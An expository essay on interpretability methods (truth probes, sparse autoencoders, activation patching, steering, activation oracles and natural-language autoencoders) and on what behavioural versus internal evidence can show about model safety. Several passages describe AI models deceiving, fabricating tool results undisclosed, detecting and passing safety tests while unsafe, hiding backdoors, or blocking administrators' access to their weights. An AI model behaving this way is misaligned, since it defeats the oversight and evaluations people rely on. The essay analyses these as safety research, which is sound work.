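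The behavioural way to check whether a model represents a statement as true is to ask it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) describes a standard version, in which the prompt gives six worked examples and then a statement with two options, A for correct and B for incorrect. If the model assigns these options probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the statement's score is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A low score means that the model is more likely to answer "incorrect" than "correct". But a statement that the model represents as false might still get a high score, for example because the model has learned to agree with the user's beliefs.

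The internal methods support three different claims. The first is that the information is *present*, meaning that someone could work out from the activations whether the statement is false. The second, stronger claim is that the model *uses* the information to produce its answer. Presence doesn't imply use, because a network can carry information that no later layer uses. The third is that *changing* the activations changes the answer. This can happen even if the model doesn't normally rely on those activations, because an artificial change may disturb other things as well.

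### Training a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each through the model, and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token, when the model has read the whole statement. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the statements and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes

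$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled statements, and $g$ turns the result into a probability. The model's own weights stay as they were.

The mean-difference probe is even simpler and needs hardly any training. It scores each input along a direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Heidari and colleagues' measure of evaluation awareness also scores inputs along a direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained four kinds of truth probe on 80% of its statements and tested them on the other 20%. Two standard linear classifiers were the most accurate, the mean-difference probe did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model.

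*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces this work back to 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell showed that a model's activations can predict whether a statement is true. Burns and colleagues found truth-related directions without truth labels, and Marks and Tegmark showed that mean-difference probes trained on one factual subject can also work on some others.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text might encode whether statements are true. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later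 developed an internal direction that separated true from false, after which its predictions improved. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe shows less, since the model may store the information in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

### How often a probe's alarms are right

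Evaluators would like to use probes as alarms, for instance to flag deceptive answers while a model is in use. The training data then consists of honest and deceptive answers instead of true and false statements. Suppose that such a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. The share of its alarms that are right is

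$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%$$

About nine in ten answers that the probe flags are honest, although the probe is accurate by ordinary standards. A laboratory test could easily fail to show this. If half the answers in the test set were deceptive, about 99% of those the probe flagged would be deceptive.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time may still be useful. It reduces 100,000 answers to 1,094 to check, and only about 1 in 20,000 of the answers it does not flag is deceptive. But a company could not reasonably block a user or withdraw a model because of a single alarm. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 honest answers. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would require testing more than 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

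If a second probe had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the figure would rise to about 90% for answers that both flag. Two probes that read the same activations will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge that reads only the model's outputs.

### Decomposing activations into features

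Training a probe requires someone to think of a property first and label examples of it, but a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns a large set of *features* and rewrites activations as combinations of a few of them. Each feature is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation for this, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

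The autoencoder has an encoder $E$, which turns the activations $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder $D$, which multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results together. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the original activations. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers usually fix the length of every feature's direction at one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

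The features are unnamed after training, so a person or a language model names each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In the running example, a researcher could feed in true and false statements and look for a feature that is active mostly on the false ones. Like a successful probe, such a feature would show that the information is present. It would also suggest that falsehood is one of the model's own categories, because the features were learned without labels. To learn whether the model uses the feature, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting it to zero and checking whether the model's answers change.

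### Swapping activations between two runs

The most direct way to test whether a model uses an internal attribute is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher asks the model "The capital of France is Paris. True or false?" and saves the activations. The researcher then asks "The capital of France is Rome. True or false?", but replaces the activations at one layer and token with those saved from the Paris run. If the model now answers "true", the copied activations carried information that later layers used.

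Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.95 in the Paris run and 0.05 in the Rome run, and a swap raises the probability in the Rome run to 0.77. The swap has closed 80% of the gap. The researcher can map where the relevant information travels by repeating the swap for every layer, token and attention head.

The results need careful reading. A swap at the word "Rome" in an early layer will probably close the whole gap, but only because the rest of the network now in effect reads "Paris". Even at the last token, the copied activations carry other information about Paris along with whether the statement is true. Barez and colleagues describe a narrower swap that copies only the part of the activations lying along a probe's direction $w$. If $h_P$ and $h_R$ are the activations for Paris and Rome, the patched activations are

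$$h_R + \frac{(h_P - h_R)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

If this small change also shifts the answer towards "true", that is much stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

Swapping tests whether some information is enough to change the answer. To test whether the model needs that information, researchers can delete it by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, a method called *amnesic probing*. If the model then judges statements less accurately, the deleted information probably contributed. If its accuracy doesn't change, the model may still have been using the information, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Deletion can also damage other concepts, which would make the information seem more important than it is.

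### Steering

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ could be the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the model starts to classify the statement about Rome as true, changing the activations along $v$ changes its behaviour.

Successful steering is weaker evidence about how the model normally works than a successful swap of activations. The model produced the swapped activations for a real input, whereas strong steering can create values that never arise naturally. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may also affect several features at once, or produce the desired answer through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. A researcher should at least compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. Reversing the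 question also helps. If the steered model says "yes" both to "Is this statement right?" and to "Is this statement wrong?", the direction probably promotes the word "yes" and has little to do with truth.

A direction can pass a steering test and still be a poor guide to what the model represents on a new input. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found one truth direction that affected the model's behaviour but failed as a probe, because it neither tracked the labels well nor carried over to other data. The paper concludes that the direction is a noisy signal with a real causal effect.

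### What truth probes detect

All these methods can produce convincing results when nothing much is there, so researchers have begun to test the methods themselves.

A probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed a *control task*, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. In the truth example, each city could get a random label that stays the same in every sentence about that city, so a probe could succeed only by memorising cities. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on truth and 55% on random labels has a selectivity of 40 points. If it scored 90% on random labels instead, its 95% on truth would be little evidence that the activations represent truth.

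Powerful probes are especially prone to this problem, so Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

Control tasks don't show whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. False statements are often less plausible as text, since "Rome" seldom follows "The capital of France is". *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on non-factual text, labelled only by the probability the model assigned to it, and tested them on true and false statements. Probes that used a quantity derived from the model's MLPs transferred better to these statements than probes that used activations, which the paper presents as evidence for its method. But if a probe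 trained without truth labels can separate true statements from false ones, an ordinary truth probe may partly be detecting plausibility. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* similarly argues that models' representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

Probes can also misclassify statements that are neither true nor false, which might include claims about an invented country. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that probes with only two categories often label such statements true or false with high confidence. Probes with a third category did substantially better, so the errors came at least partly from how researchers had set up the task.

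A probe can still serve as an alarm without revealing how a model works. If plausibility correlated reliably with deception, a probe that detected plausibility would catch deceptive answers. But that correlation may not hold on new inputs. Researchers have reported good results for deception probes in several settings but warn that the probes are not yet robust.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

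Researchers generally judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can describe its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. Across a wide range of Pythia model sizes, these autoencoders in many settings scored similarly to those for trained transformers. One plausible reason is that even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that clearly corresponds to a particular word. Heap and colleagues still consider the usual scores useful, but want researchers to report a random baseline and measure how abstract the features are.

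Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether sparse autoencoders find real features at all, because the autoencoders had also done badly on some practical tasks. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the researchers first made artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In a realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, one of the other three designs, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

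An auditor is likely to care about rare features. If a model seldom deceives anyone, the autoencoder may miss a feature for deception, and good reconstruction would not reveal the omission.

Korznikov and colleagues then ran experiments on real language models, including Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest as usual.

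| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well the features can be described | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results undermine the measures, but they don't prove that trained features are meaningless. In the random version that came closest to full training, directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from where they started. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, that is enough for a direction to line up partly with a real feature. Each autoencoder also had 73,728 features, so some would probably fall near something useful by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

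### Features that change, split or absorb one another

Barez and colleagues report that when two autoencoders are trained on the same activations and differ only in their random seed, often fewer than half of their features match. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an autoencoder can function well even if its features are not reproducible. We would expect these results if several decompositions fit the same activations about equally well, rather than there being a single set of features to find.

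Features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. A feature in a small autoencoder may split into several in a larger one. This can be an improvement, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a feature for false statements could split into separate features for wrong capitals, wrong dates and wrong sums, and an auditor who monitors only one of these would miss the other errors.

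*Absorption* is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" already represents the first letter. The loss function favours this because it penalises total feature strength. Suppose the activations for "short" are the sum of two perpendicular unit-length directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself. Two features, each of strength 1, have a total strength of 2. A single feature that points between the two directions reconstructs the same activations equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower.

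The starts-with-S feature will then look right in nearly every example that a researcher checks, but fail to activate on some words that start with S. A feature for false statements could have similar gaps, so its inactivity would be poor evidence that the model represents a statement as true. Comparing a feature with a probe for the same concept can expose such gaps, because the probe will respond where the feature doesn't.

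Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these problems mostly affect claims about a single feature from a single run. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to repeat the training with different seeds, compare designs, and confirm by intervention that a feature does what its name suggests. They also describe attempts to fine-tune the language model together with its autoencoder while keeping the feature directions close to perpendicular, which makes the features easier to recover reliably. Because this changes the model somewhat, it helps developers more than auditors of a finished system. Barez and colleagues think a probe may be the better choice for an auditor who already knows which concept to look for.

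### Putting activations into words

Newer methods use a language model to translate activations into text. Patchscopes (2024) inserts an activation into a prompt and has an unmodified model continue the prompt. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends this training to about a million examples of several kinds. The paper's *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It receives a question with placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one recorded activation at each placeholder, rescaled to match the oracle's own.

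Oracles are trained on questions such as "Is this statement true?", so they suit the running example well. Other training questions are about a model's instructions or the words just before or after an activation. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four tasks, mostly with models that had learned to hide something. The oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods on all four tasks, and matched or beat the best method of any kind on three.

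An oracle answers only the questions that someone asks. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, describe an activation without a question. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Both start by training on summaries written by Claude, and then train together to reduce the error

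$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of feature strengths. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words such as "habit" and "carrots", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though this worked only about half the time. The steering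 may have merely promoted the word "mouse", but a second experiment is less open to that objection. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and did not reproduce through Claude's public interface.

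### Whether the words come from the activations

An oracle that receives a model's activations for "The capital of France is Rome" may correctly answer that the statement is false. But it might have reconstructed the sentence from the activations and then judged it using its own knowledge of France. In that case, its answer would not be evidence of whether the model represents the statement as false. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this use of reconstructed text *text inversion*.

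A serious practical problem with methods that describe a model's activations in words is that they may reveal nothing beyond what the text already shows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model that saw only the text did at least as well as these methods on the datasets normally used to test them. An earlier critical write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes an oracle that answered questions about topics censored in China at least as well without receiving any activations.

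The same critics tried to rule out text inversion. They gave a model puzzles with or without an essential piece of information, then inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning. They used an oracle to judge from the activations on these phrases whether the model was missing information. The oracle's output was the same for the complete and incomplete puzzles in 53 of 54 cases. The experiment would be stronger if a probe had shown that the activations differed according to whether information was missing. Without that check, the oracle may have failed because there was no difference to detect.

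Even without text inversion, the oracle's answers were often of little use. The critics classed 49.4% of one set of responses as vague, such as a statement that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Specific answers could be badly wrong. In one case, the oracle described a problem about arranging plates as one about the letters in "BANANA". It did better when given a list of possible answers. When asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, it chose correctly from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the nearby words. This test had only 15 questions.

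Oracles can also miss concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present and whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. In reply to the critics, *Building Better Activation Oracles* added text written by the model itself and questions that text inversion can't answer to the training data. It reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false answers.

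Natural language autoencoders have a worse record on false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four autoencoders released by Anthropic against the text the model was reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For instance, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. Some unsupported claims may be accurate about the model, which could be predicting words that haven't appeared yet, but this doesn't justify the claims that contradict the text.

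Yet the descriptions contained a lot of real information. Given only the description, another language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged the false claims. They advise readers to trust general themes more than details, to trust claims that recur over several tokens more than isolated ones, and to confirm anything important by another method. They think unprompted descriptions have an advantage because no question has suggested an answer.

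Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training signal. For example, if an activation could point north, south, east or west, a description might correctly rule out east and west. The remaining directions still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward for this true and useful information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations. It kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

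*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that natural-language descriptions of a model's activations do more than repeat the text it read. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Some of the information in its activations was therefore missing from its ordinary answers. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the descriptions, so an evaluator with a stronger model might not have needed the activations.

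Bazzani and Mossing also created a test that comes close to checking whether a model represents a statement as false. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of its activations in these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as invented. But results varied too much between training runs for them to use the test to compare versions of the method. To reduce false claims in the descriptions, they added a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

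## What can be inferred in principle from behaviour and from internals

The main argument for looking inside AI systems has four premises:

1. A safe system and an unsafe one can give the same outputs on every test that anyone runs.
2. Evidence that is equally likely from either system can't tell them apart.
3. The two systems must differ somewhere inside.
4. People can recognise that difference.

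If all four are true, internal evidence can reveal dangers that testing can't. The first three are hard to deny when stated carefully, though they support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether people can recognise the difference.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its builders list every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with its next line. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) recounts Block's point that such a machine could pass any behavioural test of intelligence without doing any reasoning.

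Nobody could build a lookup table that covers every sensible conversation. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A language model with a trillion weights must produce its answers in a way that takes less storage. But it is easy to build a table with 1,000 entries that gets full marks on a 1,000-question test and can't answer anything else.

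A similar trick could hide a danger. A model might recognise the questions on a safety test, pass them to a harmless component, and handle everything else with a dangerous one. The test would then measure only the harmless component.

Two systems that gave the same outputs on every *possible* input would be equally safe to use as they are, whatever happened inside them. The argument therefore depends on a difference that appears only on inputs nobody tested. If testers draw inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, they will soon find a difference that affects many of them. A difference can stay hidden if it is very rare, as the rule of three implies, or if the system responds to something that distinguishes test inputs from those it meets in use, like the guardrails in Santos-Grueiro's lava grid.

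### Could pass and would pass

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule but is easy to misapply. An unsafe model may be able to pass a test and still be less likely to pass it than a safe one. Suppose every safe model passes and 60% of unsafe models do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If an evaluator starts at even odds, five passes raise them to nearly 13 to 1, provided each test catches unsafe models independently of the others. But if the unsafe models that pass do so because they can detect when they are being tested, they will pass all five, and the odds will stay at about 1.7 to 1 however many such tests the evaluator adds.

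Konigsberg correctly stresses that an output doesn't reveal which of many possible mechanisms produced it, but those mechanisms needn't be equally probable. One possible mechanism is a table of the exact test answers, but hardly anyone would suspect a released language model of being such a table, because people know roughly how developers train these models. Conclusions from tests always rest partly on background assumptions like this, so people who make different assumptions can reasonably disagree about what the same results show.

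### Whether behaviour counts before anyone knows the mechanism

Some researchers hold the stricter view that success on a test is no evidence of an ability such as understanding unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. That reason would be some relevant feature of the system, such as *symbol grounding* (a connection between its words and the things they refer to) or a particular kind of internal representation. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, calls the requirement for such a reason the *overattribution heuristic* and argues against it.

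The case for the rule begins with how readily people see minds in things. In the 1960s, people became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that listens in on two people's messages, learns the patterns, and starts to reply in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but it has no access to what the words refer to and will struggle when asked about something new, such as a coconut catapult. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the real example of a program that played the Atari game Breakout. People credited it with realising that it should dig a tunnel through the wall, yet programs of this kind often failed when researchers changed a game slightly.

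Safety testers can make the same mistake. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. Melanie Mitchell objected that people had led the model through the task with a lot of prompting. The rule is meant to prevent false alarms like this, but it doesn't address the opposite problem of a model that hides what it can do.

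Rushing objects that the rule leads to absurd beliefs. Let $H$ be the claim that a system has the ability, $E$ that it passes the test, and $A$ that it has the relevant feature. The rule requires

$$P(H\mid E) = P(H) \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(H\mid E, A) > P(H\mid A)$$

Rushing adds two assumptions that defenders of the rule also seem to make. In a system without the feature, failing the test makes the ability less likely, and among systems that pass, having the feature makes it more likely. Together these imply

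$$P(A\mid \text{not }E) > P(A\mid E)$$

The evaluator must think that a system is more likely to have the feature if it fails the test than if it passes. A dustbin would then become a better candidate for symbol grounding because it doesn't answer questions.

An invented example shows where this comes from. Suppose an evaluator assigns these probabilities to the claim that a system understands the programming language Java:

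| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 90% | 30% |
| Fails the test | 50% | 10% |

A pass makes understanding more likely in both columns. Yet the rule requires the overall probability of understanding to be the same after a pass as after a failure, say 40%. To get that result, the evaluator must give the feature a probability of about 17% after a pass and 75% after a failure.

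Someone who is certain that language models lack grounding, and that understanding requires it, can ignore every test result without contradicting themselves. But that person has already concluded that the models don't understand, so they don't need the rule.

A weaker version of the rule is that behaviour provides *very little* evidence until researchers know the mechanism. Rushing finds this view in the work of the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and argues that it usually leads to the same absurdity, but this objection is less convincing. Suppose an evaluator thinks the feature is rare, with a probability of 2% after a pass and 1% after a failure, and that the ability is almost impossible without it. If the other probabilities are as in the first column of the table, the system has the ability with a probability of about 1.8% after a pass and 0.5% after a failure. These beliefs are sensible,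 and the evaluator can stay unconvinced by a pass. But the pass is still evidence, because the ability is more than three times as likely after a pass as after a failure.

Rushing wants evaluators to consider the plausible causes of a behaviour, judge how likely the ability is under each, and weight those judgements by how probable each cause is. Surprising behaviour should also change the weights. For instance, Marcus argued in 2018 that neural networks lack the representations needed for true generalisation, but models such as GPT-6 Astra have since helped to solve open mathematical problems. On Rushing's approach, this should lower evaluators' confidence in Marcus's theory as well as raise their opinion of the models.

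### The comparison with behaviourism

Konigsberg compares current AI evaluation with behaviourism, which dominated academic psychology for roughly half a century from 1913 and accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. Psychologists eventually began to study internal processes again, and Konigsberg wants AI evaluators to do the same. Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, similarly urges researchers to uncover the mechanisms behind high scores instead of pursuing the scores themselves.

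Psychologists learned a great deal about mental processes by observing behaviour more cleverly, so the history supports looking inside less than it first seems to. In one of Konigsberg's own examples, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler relied on behaviour alone, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. They showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same object from different angles. The time people took to answer rose steadily with the difference in angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees, which suggests that they were mentally rotating one of the objects.

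Konigsberg also describes experiments in which adding one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of older language models, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg says these experiments go beyond the behavioural framework, although the experimenters used only inputs and outputs. The argument is therefore an objection to treating a count of correct answers as proof of reasoning, not to behavioural evidence in general.

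Konigsberg acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Psychologists knew that people have mental processes and disagreed only about how to study them. With neural networks, it isn't clear which computations deserve to be called reasoning, so evaluators would have to decide what counts as reasoning as well as look for it.

### What has to differ inside

If two deterministic systems give different outputs for the same input, their weights, architecture or surrounding software must differ. But testing may not reveal the difference. A lookup machine with a few harmful replies gives them only when someone types the matching inputs. Similarly, an evaluator who records a model's activations only on test inputs may find nothing unusual, and would have to study the weights or find inputs that reveal the difference.

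There will also be far too many differences, because two networks trained from different random starting points will differ in nearly every weight even if both are safe. The cause of the danger may lie outside the model, since the same weights could be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's bank account.

### Goals

It can be hard even to define the relevant difference. For example, evaluators would like to know whether a system has a harmful goal, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds problems with both behavioural and mechanistic definitions of having a goal.

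Under MacDermott and colleagues' behavioural definition, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that its choices are what one would predict if it were pursuing that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than another, and the mouse's movements can't reveal whether it wants cheese. When there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all these goals predict the same path. Adding a second mouse makes goals harder to infer, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculations then grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

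Testers can answer some of these questions by changing the maze, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread. They will never rule out every alternative, but for safety they may not need to. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. The administrators mainly need to know when it would do this, and often don't need to settle exactly what its goal is.

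One mechanistic approach is to train a probe on the activations of systems that researchers already classify as more or less goal-directed. This avoids the need for an exact definition, but relies on different systems encoding goals in similar ways. They may not, because very different mechanisms can produce the same property, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. A goal may also depend partly on the environment. A mouse that searches for anything yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. Looking inside the mouse would still be useful, because someone who found that it represents "yellow" could predict that it would also chase a lemon.

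Rajcic and Søgaard tested the mechanistic approach by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. This seems too strong, because a network's weights determine what it does, and someone could probably have identified its task by running it on a few examples of each. The classifiers failed to extract information that was there. Most probes also read activations, which may be easier to interpret than raw weights.

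Rajcic and Søgaard think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. This approach doesn't require defining goals, but the simulations are a finite set of tests and may not resemble the situations agents later face.

### Nanda's case for several imperfect layers

In 2025 Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), rejected his earlier view that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument for it was that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its thoughts would be much harder. Nanda was responding to an essay on the urgency of interpretability by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

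Nanda mainly objects to a double standard in the argument, which includes the flaws of behavioural tests but leaves out equally deep flaws in interpretability. Its tools make errors, and superposition makes activations hard to separate into concepts, so researchers can miss things even in a model that doesn't conceal them. Showing that something is absent is especially hard. If researchers find no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the part of the model they don't understand, and it is unclear whether understanding even 99% of the model would be enough to rule it out.

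One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for only 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models that they covered. Researchers may also miss something in a part they think they understand. For example, the exact strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features could carry information that the features' names don't reflect.

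Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately hide certain flaws in some kinds of model so that no practical method can detect them, even with full access to the weights.

Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system without a major breakthrough. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. Interpretability can still be useful alongside other safeguards, which might include reading a model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so the model concludes it isn't being tested, and questioning many copies separately to look for inconsistencies.

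An additional check can be valuable even if it is less accurate than the existing ones. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of unsafe models and an internal method misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 3% of unsafe models get past both. If the internal method catches only models that the tests already catch, 10% still get through. An internal method is therefore most useful if it catches the models that tests tend to miss, and its average accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

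Some commenters thought Nanda was too optimistic about behavioural methods. Companies put a lot of effort into making their released models sound friendly, so those models' answers may reveal less than those of the research models on which the methods had worked well. The released models' internals may have been under less pressure to look good. Another commenter doubted that evidence from internals would persuade others that a model was deceptive. A company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model might well want to see it misbehave first.

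### Many explanations for one small network

Researchers can know every weight in a network and still be unable to settle on one explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks trained to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of the several algorithms that compute XOR, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. A mechanistic explanation had to specify both the algorithm and where in the network each step happens.

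Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible *circuit* (a subset of the neurons and connections) as if it were a complete network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logical operations, such as AND or OR, that matched their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

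They also started from the two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to their steps. They tested each group with a demanding form of activation patching, in which the group had to respond to interventions as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Both algorithms had groups that passed perfectly, and together the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, so even successful interventions don't guarantee that an explanation is the only one.

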